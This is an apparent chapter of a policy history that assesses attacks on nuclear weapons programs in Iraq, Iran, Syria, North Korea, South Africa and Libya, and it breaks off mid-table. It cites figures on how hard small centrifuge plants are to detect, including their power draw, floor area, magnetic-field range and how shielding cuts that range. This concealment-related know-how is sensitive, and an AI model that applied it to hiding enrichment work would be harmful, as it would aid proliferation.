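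A strike would probably have delayed these bombs by only a few years rather than prevented them. North Korea's arsenal has nevertheless made later action much harder. American officials again debated a limited attack in 2017, according to *Hinge Points*, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker's history of the program. By then North Korea was close to being able to hit the American mainland. In Kuhn (2026), *North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's*, a South Korean analyst describes a North Korean law requiring automatic nuclear retaliation if an attack kills the country's leaders. North Korea added the rule to its constitution in March 2026, shortly after an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader.

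## Nuclear sites that attackers did not know about

To hit the right targets, an air force must know where a country's nuclear sites are and what each one does. American planners did not know enough about what China's sites did in 1964, when they considered a raid on Baotou and underestimated the importance of Lanzhou. Later attackers had more trouble finding sites because Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all turned to gas centrifuges, which are much easier to hide than reactors.

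### Why centrifuges are hard to find

A reactor like al-Kibar produces about 25 megawatts of heat and needs a river or a cooling tower to carry it away. It gives off no heat before it starts up, which is partly why Israel identified al-Kibar so late. A centrifuge plant is hard to notice even when it is running. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considers a plant with 1,000 of Pakistan's second-generation centrifuges, which could make 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium a year, enough for one implosion bomb. The plant would use about 200 kilowatts, less than 1 percent of the reactor's heat output, and take up about 500 square meters, a little more than a basketball court.

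The plant would also release almost nothing. The gas in its pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in instead of letting uranium out. Habib calculated that sensors could detect the magnetic field from the motors of 1,000 unshielded centrifuges at one or two kilometers. An aluminum casing one centimeter thick would cut that range to 150 meters at most, so a search team would already have to know roughly where the plant was.

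The conversion plant that makes uranium hexafluoride for the centrifuges may be easier to find than the centrifuges themselves. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6 Released*, proposes sampling the air for particles that form when some of the gas escapes, though he had little emissions data. But a state that already has a stock of hexafluoride, as Iran does, could enrich it without running a conversion plant.

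Enrichment used to be very hard to hide. In a passage reprinted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp writes that the wartime American plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and employed about 12,000 people at its peak. He estimates that by 2014 a centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year might have cost as little as $20 million and run on a single diesel generator. But that estimate applies only to builders who already know how to make such a plant. Iran needed about 20 years to buy, build and run centrifuges on a similar scale, and over that long a period, purchases of special steel, bearings and electronics can reveal a program.

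### Iraq in 1991

Iraq's purchases alerted Western governments to its centrifuge program. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Early Western Assessments*, these governments were sure by early 1990 that Iraq meant to build a secret centrifuge plant, but they thought a bomb unlikely before 1995 without substantial foreign help. That date was close to later estimates, but it did not help attackers choose targets.

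The table takes its count of nuclear sites from the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993), a study the US Air Force commissioned after the war.

| Date | Nuclear sites identified | By whom |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 1991, on the eve of the bombing | 2: the Tuwaitha complex and a uranium mine | Air planners |
| End of February 1991 | 8 | Air planners |
| October 1991 | 21, of which 16 were main facilities | UN inspectors |

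When the fighting stopped, the Defense Intelligence Agency rated five of the eight known targets destroyed, two damaged and one still operational. Those eight were fewer than half of Iraq's nuclear sites. According to the survey, the bombing only "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb. The survey also faults the planners for not thinking through how Iraq, which had lost Osirak ten years earlier, might hide what it valued most.

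Coalition aircraft hit some important sites without understanding their purpose. They bombed Ash Sharqat, in northern Iraq, as a suspected missile site. At Tarmiya, near Baghdad, a plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which persuaded the coalition that the building mattered, and it ordered a large raid. The coalition never attacked Furat, which it took for a general industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). A CIA report in Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* describes Furat as an empty shell at the time, but one that could later have made centrifuges and housed at least a pilot group of them.

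Attackers who knew a site's location could still miss its contents. Once the war began, Iraq moved nuclear fuel and critical machinery from known sites such as Tuwaitha into nearby fields.

Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat were twin plants for electromagnetic separation, the largest part of the program that Western agencies had missed. At full capacity Tarmiya would have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, about as much as Habib's small centrifuge plant. Tarmiya should have been easy to find, because its main building had nearly 20 times the floor area of the centrifuge plant and its substation could supply almost 900 times the power.

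Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* why nobody recognized it. Experts had dismissed the method. According to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, American analysts remembered it from the 1940s as slow and inefficient, and did not consider how modern computer controls could improve it. Iraq could buy all the parts without special export licenses. It ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings and machined them in Iraq. The power line to Tarmiya ran underground for several kilometers. The plant had no visible air defenses or rows of fences because the whole surrounding area was closed to outsiders.

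Iraq had eight of the 70 planned separators running at Tarmiya when the bombing began. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but say they do not know whether it could have made all 70 work as designed.

IAEA inspectors had been visiting Tuwaitha for years while Iraqi scientists developed the separators in other buildings there. The agency checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. According to an account published by CNS, a nonproliferation research center, Saddam once asked Jafar whether staying in the NPT would hinder the secret program, and Jafar told him it would not.

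After the war, the inspectors had the right to go anywhere, and they were also helped by an Iraqi engineer who defected in May 1991, during the first team's visit, and described the electromagnetic enrichment program. On 28 June another team arrived unannounced at a military compound in Fallujah. Guards kept the team out, but some of the inspectors saw from a water tower that about 100 trucks were leaving by the back. The inspectors chased the convoy and photographed it while Iraqis shot at them. Iraq then admitted to its enrichment programs, though inspectors needed many more years to establish all the main facts, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

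### Natanz and Fordow

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. Habib cites this as a case where satellite photographs were of little use until somebody supplied a location. US intelligence may already have been watching the site, so the announcement shows only when the public learned of it. IAEA inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found more than 100 centrifuges in the pilot plant and underground halls meant for tens of thousands. The rules Iran then followed required it to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so building Natanz in secret did not in itself break them.

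Iran declared its Fordow enrichment plant in a letter to the IAEA in September 2009, probably because it had learned that the United States already knew about the site. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the plant publicly, and American officials said they had known about it for years. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make weapons material.

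The United States had almost sixteen years to plan its June 2025 attack on Fordow because the site became known while Iran was still building it. Iran declared its next enrichment plant, at Isfahan, only the day before the bombing began.

### The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon

On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker and two colleagues from Stanford University into a building at Yongbyon. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) writes that he had expected the country to have a few small groups of centrifuges. From an observation deck he saw two long halls full of them, 2,000 by his hosts' count. He had been in the same building in February 2008, when it still housed equipment for making reactor fuel.

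Hecker's hosts claimed that the plant had a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. He calculated that this was enough to produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two implosion bombs, if North Korea rearranged the centrifuges. He could not confirm that the plant was running. American analysts had studied Yongbyon from above for decades, but satellite images of the building showed only its new blue roof.

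The North Koreans said they had started work in April 2009 and finished a few days before the visit. Iran had taken longer, so they had very likely practiced somewhere else first. Hecker worried most that there was a second plant, of equal or greater size, already set up to make bomb material. He thought it would be hard to detect, since nobody had noticed this one "in the middle of the Yongbyon fuel fabrication site".

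### False alarms

Attackers also mistake other objects for their targets. In 1991 coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile missile launchers in Iraq. Iraq probably had fewer than 40, and the Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the crews had apparently hit decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked similar on their sensors.

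In August 1998 American newspapers reported that US intelligence suspected North Korea of hiding a nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri, northwest of Yongbyon. A secret reactor or reprocessing plant there would have broken the Agreed Framework. After months of negotiation North Korea let in an American team, which found empty, unfinished tunnels in May 1999. North Korea had time to remove equipment before the visit, but it could not easily have changed the tunnels, and the State Department concluded that they were unsuitable for a reactor like Yongbyon's. Bombing the mountain would have destroyed no nuclear equipment and risked the war that planners had feared in 1994.

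The mistake about Iraq had far worse consequences. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and would probably have a bomb within the decade. Much of the case rested on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, but specialists at the Energy Department thought they were probably for something else. UN inspectors returned that November, and on 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived program. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. Its search teams were led at first by David Kay, who had helped expose Iraq's real program in 1991. They found that the program had ended that year and that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

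The intelligence failures of 1991 probably contributed to the false alarm about Iraq in 2002, because analysts who had overlooked a huge program were inclined to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Iraq's account of its weapons program also had gaps. Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* cites a watchdog group's complaint that Iraq had never handed over two bomb designs or certain weapon components. But the designs dated from before 1991, and their absence was weak evidence that anyone was still using them.

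An attacker can reduce its misses by treating more tunnels and factories as suspect, but it will then bomb more places like Kumchang-ri.

### The odds of knowing every site

If a program has ten sites and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of knowing about each, independently of the others, the chance of knowing about all ten is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). The table shows how this chance changes with the number of sites and the quality of the intelligence.

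| Chance of knowing each site | Knows all 5 | Knows all 10 | Knows all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A missed site matters only if the state can continue its program with what remains. Syria's fuel plant, which Israel missed in 2007, was useless without the reactor. If only two of the ten sites could each keep a program going, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of knowing about each one would know about both 81 percent of the time. In Iran, one small enrichment hall might be enough to keep the program going, because the uranium already enriched to 60 percent needs little further enrichment.

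The chances of finding each site are also not fully independent. A state that hides one site well probably hides others, and one defector or stolen laptop can expose several at once. At the extreme, an attacker might have a 90 percent chance of recruiting a source who knows every site, and otherwise know nothing. It would then have a 90 percent chance of knowing all ten sites, compared with 35 percent if the chances were independent, but a 10 percent chance of missing the entire program. Real cases fall somewhere in between, so an attacker who discovers one secret plant should suspect that there may be more.

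The attacker also does not know how many sites there are. The planners of January 1991 could not have calculated their odds because they had no way to tell that their two targets belonged to a program with 21 sites.

### Inspectors as a source of targets

Inspectors can greatly improve the odds of finding nuclear sites, because they can look inside a building and ask what it is for. In Iraq they identified more than twice as many nuclear sites as the coalition had found by the end of the war. In North Korea a single visit settled the main question about Kumchang-ri.

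Bombing tends to end inspectors' access. In December 1998, after months of Iraqi obstruction, the UN withdrew its inspectors just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Fuhrmann finds that only one of the targets, a plant with machine tools for centrifuges, was apparently relevant to the nuclear program. The inspectors stayed out for almost four years, and American analysts wrote their mistaken October 2002 estimate without recent inspection reports. In Iran, the attacks of June 2025 also ended the near-daily inspections of the enrichment plants.

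A government has even more reason to keep inspectors out if it thinks they are choosing targets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Iran therefore has some grounds to suspect that inspectors would report how well American weapons had worked, even if the suspicion is also a convenient excuse.

Attacks have occasionally been followed by more inspection. In January 1993 the United States hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah with cruise missiles to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, who then continued their work. But Iraq had already lost a war, and the Security Council had made inspections a condition of the cease-fire.

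## How the weapons programs of Libya, South Africa and Iraq ended

South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, Libya traded away a program that barely worked, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's program after its military defeat. Only Iraq had its nuclear sites bombed, which suggests that force is not the main way to end a nuclear program.

### South Africa's bombs and who wanted them gone

South Africa mined its own uranium and by 1977 was enriching it next to its Pelindaba research center. In 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster had turned a study of nuclear explosives for mining into a weapons program. Soon afterwards South African troops were fighting in Angola against forces backed by Cuba and the Soviet Union. In Gulf News' *South Africa*, F. W. de Klerk, the country's last white president, says the plan was to reveal the bombs to one or more major powers if the situation in the region deteriorated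 badly, to persuade them to intervene.

South Africa's program was cheap, at $250 million according to the Los Angeles Times' 1993 editorial *A First in the Age of the Atom*. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* reports that it produced six gun-type weapons, each with 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Foreign governments spent more than a decade trying to stop South Africa's weapons program with threats and sanctions. In July 1977 Soviet satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, which warned South Africa in August of "the most serious consequences". Vorster called off a test and promised not to build a bomb, but continued the program in secret. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) uses South African records to explain why further pressure failed.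 South Africa's leaders believed the threats, but the same governments were also punishing them for apartheid, so they expected the sanctions to continue even if they joined the NPT. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder for the target to believe that giving in will end the punishment.

De Klerk became president in September 1989. According to South African History Online, he decided in principle to end the program after a cabinet committee met that November, and issued the written order on 26 February 1990. Technicians melted down the bomb cores, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until March 1993.

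De Klerk's own explanation, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, was that the Cold War had ended and 50,000 Cuban troops had left Angola. This is true but incomplete. South Africa built another warhead in 1989, after the December 1988 agreement on the Cuban withdrawal, so peace in Angola made the bombs less useful but did not by itself make the government give them up.

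De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Soon after taking office, he told officials that the country could regain respect only by becoming a full democracy and giving up its arsenal. The foreign ministry had argued a year earlier that the bombs were adding to the pressure on South Africa. But the main American sanctions law set five conditions for relief, all concerning apartheid and political freedom, so South Africa stood to gain much more from ending apartheid than from giving up the bombs.

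Babbage, in *White Elephants*, prefers a third explanation, that the white government disarmed to "tie the hands" of the African National Congress (ANC), Nelson Mandela's party, which was likely to govern next. De Klerk denied this, but he could hardly have admitted it while negotiating with the ANC. The timing supports Babbage, since De Klerk announced Mandela's release and signed the dismantling order in the same month. On the other hand, he left the uranium in the country, where the ANC would inherit it. But under the NPT, inspectors would monitor it, and a new government would have to break the treaty to build a bomb.

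The expected change of government probably best explains why South Africa gave up its weapons when it did, and the end of the war made disarming less risky. De Klerk's own views mattered too. The FW de Klerk Foundation says he had always doubted that the weapons made sense, whereas his predecessor, P. W. Botha, had faced much the same sanctions and kept building weapons.

The only effect force had on South Africa's disarmament was to make officials less open about it. In 1991 they watched inspectors in Iraq destroying equipment and feared the same treatment if they admitted to having built bombs. They decided to admit only that they had enriched uranium, and destroyed some of their records. The uranium itself could still be measured. The IAEA confirmed the dismantling in August 1994, but even with South Africa's cooperation it took almost two decades, until 2010, to conclude that no significant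 quantity of uranium was missing, because inspectors had to open and measure many drums of waste.

### What Libya had bought

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and began seeking a bomb the following year. He first tried to buy one from China, Pakistan and India in turn, but all three refused. Libya then bought equipment it could not use. An IAEA team that visited around the end of the 1970s found expensive instruments "idling because of the shortage of personnel". In 1986 Libya received the parts of a uranium conversion plant without assembly instructions, and did not put it together until 1998.

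From 1997 Libya's main supplier was the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist. Pauly and Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, list what it obtained from Khan and others:

| When | What Libya obtained | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 complete older centrifuges and most parts for 200 more | Tests without uranium in 2002 |
| From 2000 | Two advanced centrifuges and an order for 10,000 more | Parts still arriving in 2003 |
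| 2000 to 2002 | Several cylinders of uranium hexafluoride | No known enrichment |
| 2001 to 2002 | Blueprint of a nuclear weapon | No bomb built |

Libya had nothing close to a working plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges, which could have supplied several bombs a year. Braut-Hegghammer, whom Pauly quotes, thinks the project is "better described as a plan than a program" because Libya lacked engineers who could make the equipment it bought work. American intelligence estimated in 2003 that Libya could have a warhead by 2007, but analysts later thought this overestimated what Libya could do.

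Pauly accepts that the program struggled but thinks its weakness does not explain why Gaddafi gave it up. Libyan leaders believed in 2003 that they were only a few years from a bomb, and they had kept spending heavily. If he is right, Gaddafi thought he was giving up something valuable. But Libya had been trying for thirty-three years, and even if Gaddafi expected success, he might have doubted that it would come soon enough to justify the sanctions.

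### The bargain of December 2003

The United States had been trying to change Libya's behavior, or its government, since the 1980s. In April 1986 it bombed Libyan military sites and one of Gaddafi's homes after a bombing in Berlin killed American soldiers. Gaddafi responded that Arabs needed a nuclear bomb to defend themselves. In December 1988 Libyan agents blew up an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and in 1992 the UN imposed sanctions because Libya would not surrender two suspects.

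Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions. In secret talks the next month, Libya offered to end its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. American negotiators set the offer aside because they wanted to settle Lockerbie first and their intelligence agencies saw no urgent danger from Libya's weapons. Meanwhile, Libya placed its large order with Khan, so either the offer was insincere or Gaddafi was keeping the nuclear option open in case the talks failed.

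The talks stopped in 2000 and resumed in October 2001. By March 2003, British officials thought the Libyans were ready "to deal for real" about the weapons, and in August Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the families of the Lockerbie victims. In early October, Western governments seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, in the Italian port of Taranto. Libya then let American and British experts into its laboratories. On 19 December it announced that it would give up all its programs and accept inspections.

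George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq that March with Libya's decision. American soldiers had captured Saddam Hussein six days before Libya's announcement. But Gaddafi was apparently ready to agree before the capture, and Pauly reports that the pictures of Saddam made him hesitate until another telephone call with the other side. Jentleson and Whytock conclude that force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. The invasion may have hurried Gaddafi, but the agreement came late partly because the Americans had chosen to settle Lockerbie before dealing with the weapons.

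Sanctions gave Libya a more lasting reason to make a deal. It had built its oil industry with American equipment, and by 1999 its engineers were searching junkyards for spare parts. Rising prices had roughly doubled Libya's oil income by 2003, so the country was not desperate for cash, but it needed American technology and investment to revive its aging oil fields. The United States would not allow either while Libya had a weapons program.

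The seizure at Taranto helped because Libya could no longer credibly deny having an enrichment program, and admitting to one would tell the Americans little that was new. The last obstacle was Gaddafi's fear that the United States would overthrow him even if he gave up his weapons. He repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States wanted a change of policy, not of government, and received them through the British.

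Libya's technical failure made the deal easier for both sides to accept. Gaddafi had no bomb to give up, and the United States was lifting sanctions on a country that no longer worried it much. The deal probably did little to delay a Libyan bomb, because Libya might never have built one anyway, but it provided a great deal of information about Khan's customers and products.

### The lesson of Gaddafi's fall

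In March 2011, after a rebellion against Gaddafi began, the United States, France, Britain and other countries started bombing his forces. Rebels killed him that October. The intervention had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but governments with nuclear programs noticed that the states that had negotiated his disarmament helped overthrow him eight years later.

Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 deal a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi the same month for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West. When John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for disarming North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials were furious and threatened to cancel a planned summit.

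It is hard to say how much Gaddafi's fall changed what these governments did. North Korea had tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, so it already had reason enough to keep its weapons, and Libya became a good example to cite in defense of that policy. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment in 2013 and 2015, after Gaddafi's death, but kept its centrifuges. The most likely effect is that governments became less willing to give up everything at once in return for promises.

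A finished bomb might well have deterred the 2011 bombing of Libya. But if Gaddafi had kept his program, it would more likely have produced crates of unassembled parts by then, and those would have given his enemies another reason to attack.

### Iraq under inspection and sanctions

In 1991 the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait could impose terms that neither South Africa nor Libya would have accepted. The cease-fire resolution, passed on 3 April, banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Inspectors could go anywhere and destroy any banned weapons they found. Sanctions on Iraqi trade would last until the inspectors were satisfied, and if Iraq broke the terms, the war could legally resume.

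Saddam first ordered his scientists to restart the centrifuge program. He soon changed his mind, apparently because he feared another attack, and had most of the forbidden equipment secretly destroyed. His officials admitted only what they thought inspectors already knew, and expected this to satisfy the UN quickly. But when inspectors later asked for proof of the destruction, Iraq had often destroyed the records too.

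Inspectors demolished eight buildings at Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on bomb design. They also wanted to stay, and a resolution of October 1991 required permanent monitoring. Iraq resisted until November 1993 because it equated inspectors with continued sanctions, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal and released boxes of documents, which it had planted on his chicken farm so that it could blame him for hiding them.

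Pauly argues that Iraq was by then mostly telling the truth, and that each confession made inspectors more suspicious of what it might still be hiding. The United States also gave Saddam little reason to keep cooperating. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the idea of lifting sanctions even if Iraq disarmed. Saddam told his advisers that he could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and in August 1998 he stopped cooperating.

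The United States bombed Iraq in January 1993, and American and British forces did so again in December 1998. Reiter (2006) points out in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* that Iraq's nuclear program was dormant both times, so the attacks could not delay it.

Iraq did not restart the program even in the years that followed without inspectors. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, reported in 2004 that Iraq's ability to rebuild the program had "progressively decayed" since it ended in 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). But Duelfer thought Saddam was still interested in weapons. He told senators that Saddam aimed to get rid of sanctions first and that weapons would come later, PBS (2004) reported. Duelfer's team found no formal written plan for this, according to RFE/RL. Saddam kept few records of such matters, so the finding about his ambition relies heavily on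 what he and his associates said in captivity and is much less firm than the finding that the program had ended.

If Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb in about 1995, it had lost at least eight years by 2003 and would have needed several more to start again. That delay is longer than any recorded air strike is likely to have caused, except perhaps the one on Syria.

### What it cost to keep Iraq disarmed

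The UN had to maintain three kinds of control over Iraq at once. Inspectors needed access to any building, document or scientist. Customs officials and navies had to keep out forbidden imports. Iraq also had to face a threat credible enough to make it let the inspectors work, so American and British forces stayed in the region and patrolled much of its airspace for twelve years. The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that this containment cost the United States about $14.5 billion a year. At that rate, one year cost nearly 60 times as much as South Africa's whole bomb program, before adjusting for inflation.

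Iraqis suffered far more from sanctions. Before 1990, Iraq imported about 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. Its economy reached its low point in 1995, according to the Iraq Survey Group, and the following year Saddam accepted a UN program that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. At first the program allowed sales of only $1 billion every ninety days, or about $4 billion a year.

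The suffering and the profits from evading sanctions weakened support for them. France, Russia and China wanted to ease the sanctions, while Saddam used oil contracts to win friends abroad. Duelfer described sanctions as "in free fall" by 2001. The Sun Journal reported that he told Congress they had partly worked but could not have lasted.

Demetrius Perricos, then the UN's chief weapons inspector, objected that this ignored the plans for monitoring. In the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*, he says that inspectors would have stayed after sanctions ended, so Saddam would never have been free to do as he liked. The UN resolutions did provide for continued monitoring. But Saddam had stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998, which led to four days of bombing, and without sanctions the UN would have had even less to threaten him with.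 Monitoring alone might have given good warning of a new program, but stopping the program would still have required governments willing to act.

The other weakness was that nobody outside Iraq could tell how well the controls had worked. Saddam let inspectors back in under the threat of invasion. They found no nuclear program, but the United States invaded anyway. The war removed Saddam and with him the ambition to rebuild, but it cost far more than the controls that had already ended his program.

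### What ended each program, and what force contributed

| Country | How far it got | Main cause of the end | Force over the program | What could have revived it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six bombs | Its leaders no longer wanted them | None | A new decision by its government |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | A bargain | None directly, but the invasion of Iraq suggested a threat | A collapse of the bargain |
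| Iraq | Pilot enrichment and an unfinished design | Control imposed from outside | A lost war, later strikes and an invasion | An end to the controls while Saddam ruled |

The categories overlap, because de Klerk hoped for something in return and Gaddafi wanted foreign investment more by 2003 than he had in 1986. Still, the categories help explain why outsiders had to do so much more in Iraq than in South Africa.

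The threat of force worked best in Iraq in 1991. Saddam abandoned a restart he had already ordered, because the army that had just defeated him might return and because he believed that complying would soon end the sanctions. By 1998 he still expected to be bombed if he didn't comply, but he no longer expected any reward for complying, and he refused. Gaddafi did get an assurance that he would be rewarded, and he agreed after a less direct threat.

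Reiter recommends more deliberate use of pledges not to invade, offered in exchange for large concessions on weapons. Libya is evidence that such an offer can work. NATO's intervention there in 2011 makes it harder to repeat, since the next government will want something better than a pledge, and it is hard to think what that would be.

Threats can also make a government want a bomb more. Libya became more committed to its program after the American raid of 1986, and South Africa built its arsenal partly because it feared Soviet and Cuban forces. The departure of those forces did more to bring about South Africa's disarmament than any foreign threat.

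South Africa kept its scientists and the 300 to 360 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from its bombs. That is more than the 284 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that Iran could have made from the 60 percent enriched uranium it held in June 2025. Inspectors knew where South Africa's uranium was, and its government had no use for a bomb, so nobody had a reason to attack.

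## What the nuclear cases have in common and where they differ

South Africa and Libya gave up their programs without an attack on any of their nuclear sites. The table covers the programs that attackers struck, plus two cases in which an agreement or inspectors held a program back. It lists the net delay to a first bomb, which can be negative.

| Target | Means | Lowest credible delay | Highest credible delay | Response | Outcome |
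|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, Osirak, 1981 | Air raid | Minus 3 years | 5 years | Larger, secret enrichment program | Continued until the 1991 war |
| Iraq, all known sites, 1991 | Air campaign | Almost none | Not known | Hid equipment, planned a restart | Inspectors took over within months |
| Syria, al-Kibar, 2007 | Air raid | 4 years | Permanent | Denial, no known second reactor | Ended, verified in 2026 |
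| Iran, Natanz, from about 2007 | Malware | None | 1 year | More output per centrifuge | Continued |
| Iran, Natanz, 2020 and 2021 | Explosions | Below zero | Not known | Enrichment to 60 percent | Continued |
| Iran, scientists, 2010 to 2026 | Killings | None | Just over 1 year | Deputies, safe houses | Unresolved |
| Iran, enrichment plants, 2025 | Bombing | 6 months | 2 years | Shut out inspectors | Unresolved |
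| North Korea, 1994 to 2002 | Negotiated freeze | 4 years | 8 years | Secret uranium work | Bomb test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1991 to 2003 | Inspections and sanctions | 8 years | Permanent | Partial cooperation, then refusal | Never restarted |

The figures for the 2025 bombing are based on the assumption that Iran wanted a bomb immediately. They would be lower if Iran had only been keeping the option open and the bombing persuaded it to build one.

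The strike on Al-Kibar is the only attack that credibly delayed a nuclear program by more than a year even on the lowest estimate. The lowest estimates for the North Korean freeze and the inspections in Iraq show a delay at least as long.

### What makes an attack likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical analysis found that this was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made little difference.

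Fuhrmann writes that every state without nuclear weapons that had been attacked by the early 2010s was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India had also considered or built a bomb. He thinks Israel left Algeria's reactors alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. The targets of attacks that were planned or proposed but never carried out were more varied. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked Washington to help it attack an important South African nuclear plant.

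In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear program was less likely than the press suggested, because the two countries had no history of direct war. Israel and Iran then struck each other's territory in April and October 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025. That order of events fits their theory well, though one case can't confirm it.

### How much evidence there is that attacks gain time

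*Attacking the Atom* finds that the 16 attacks it studied were more effective than skeptics claim, though less so than advocates claim. But Reiter, who also looked at attacks on chemical and biological programs, finds that the attacks he studied were generally unsuccessful.

The sixteen attacks Fuhrmann describes up to 2007 hit the nuclear programs of only four countries without the bomb: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Several were repeat attacks on the same plant. Two of the targets, a heavy water plant in Norway and Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, show how a successful attack on a building can have little effect on a weapons program.

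Heavy water, like graphite, lets a reactor run on natural uranium. Before the war, only the Vemork plant in Norway made it in quantity, using very cheap hydroelectric power. German researchers relied on Vemork, which Germany controlled after occupying Norway. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) describes four operations against this supply. In November 1942, two gliders carrying British soldiers crashed, and 41 soldiers and airmen died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans. In February 1943, nine Norwegians blew up the heavy water cells and stopped production for five months. In November 1943, 173 American bombers did little damage to the cells, which were in a cellar, but Germany then halted production and tried to ship its stock home. In February 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry carrying most of that stock.

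About 80 people died in the operations, which roughly halved the heavy water Germany received, to 2.5 tons. The operations did not delay a German bomb, because Germany had given up on building one by the autumn of 1942, before the first raid. Its physicists had told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three or four years. The shortage probably held back their more modest work on a reactor to power submarines.

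The Allies knew the heavy-water plant at Vemork in detail because Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had advised on its construction, had escaped to Britain and briefed the saboteurs. But they knew very little about the German program that used the heavy water, so they could not tell whether they were stopping a bomb. Attacking the plant was still a reasonable precaution, given how fast their own bomb project was advancing.

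Iraq first bombed Bushehr on 24 March 1984 and attacked it several more times during its war with Iran, despite an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations. The unfinished plant, which Iran was building with West German help, was meant to produce electricity. According to Fuhrmann, the raids were part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy, so Iraq may not have been trying to delay a bomb. Russia eventually completed the plant, but Iran's route to bomb material was the centrifuges at Natanz, which the damage to Bushehr did not slow.

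### Testing the conditions for a long delay

According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, some attacks worked better because the targets were concentrated in one place, the attacker had good intelligence and the program depended on foreign suppliers. *Attacking the Atom* adds that the successful attacks came early. The next table shows which of these conditions each case met.

| Case | One choke point | Needed foreign suppliers | Early stage | Attacker knew the key sites | Highest credible delay |
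|---|---|---|---|---|---|
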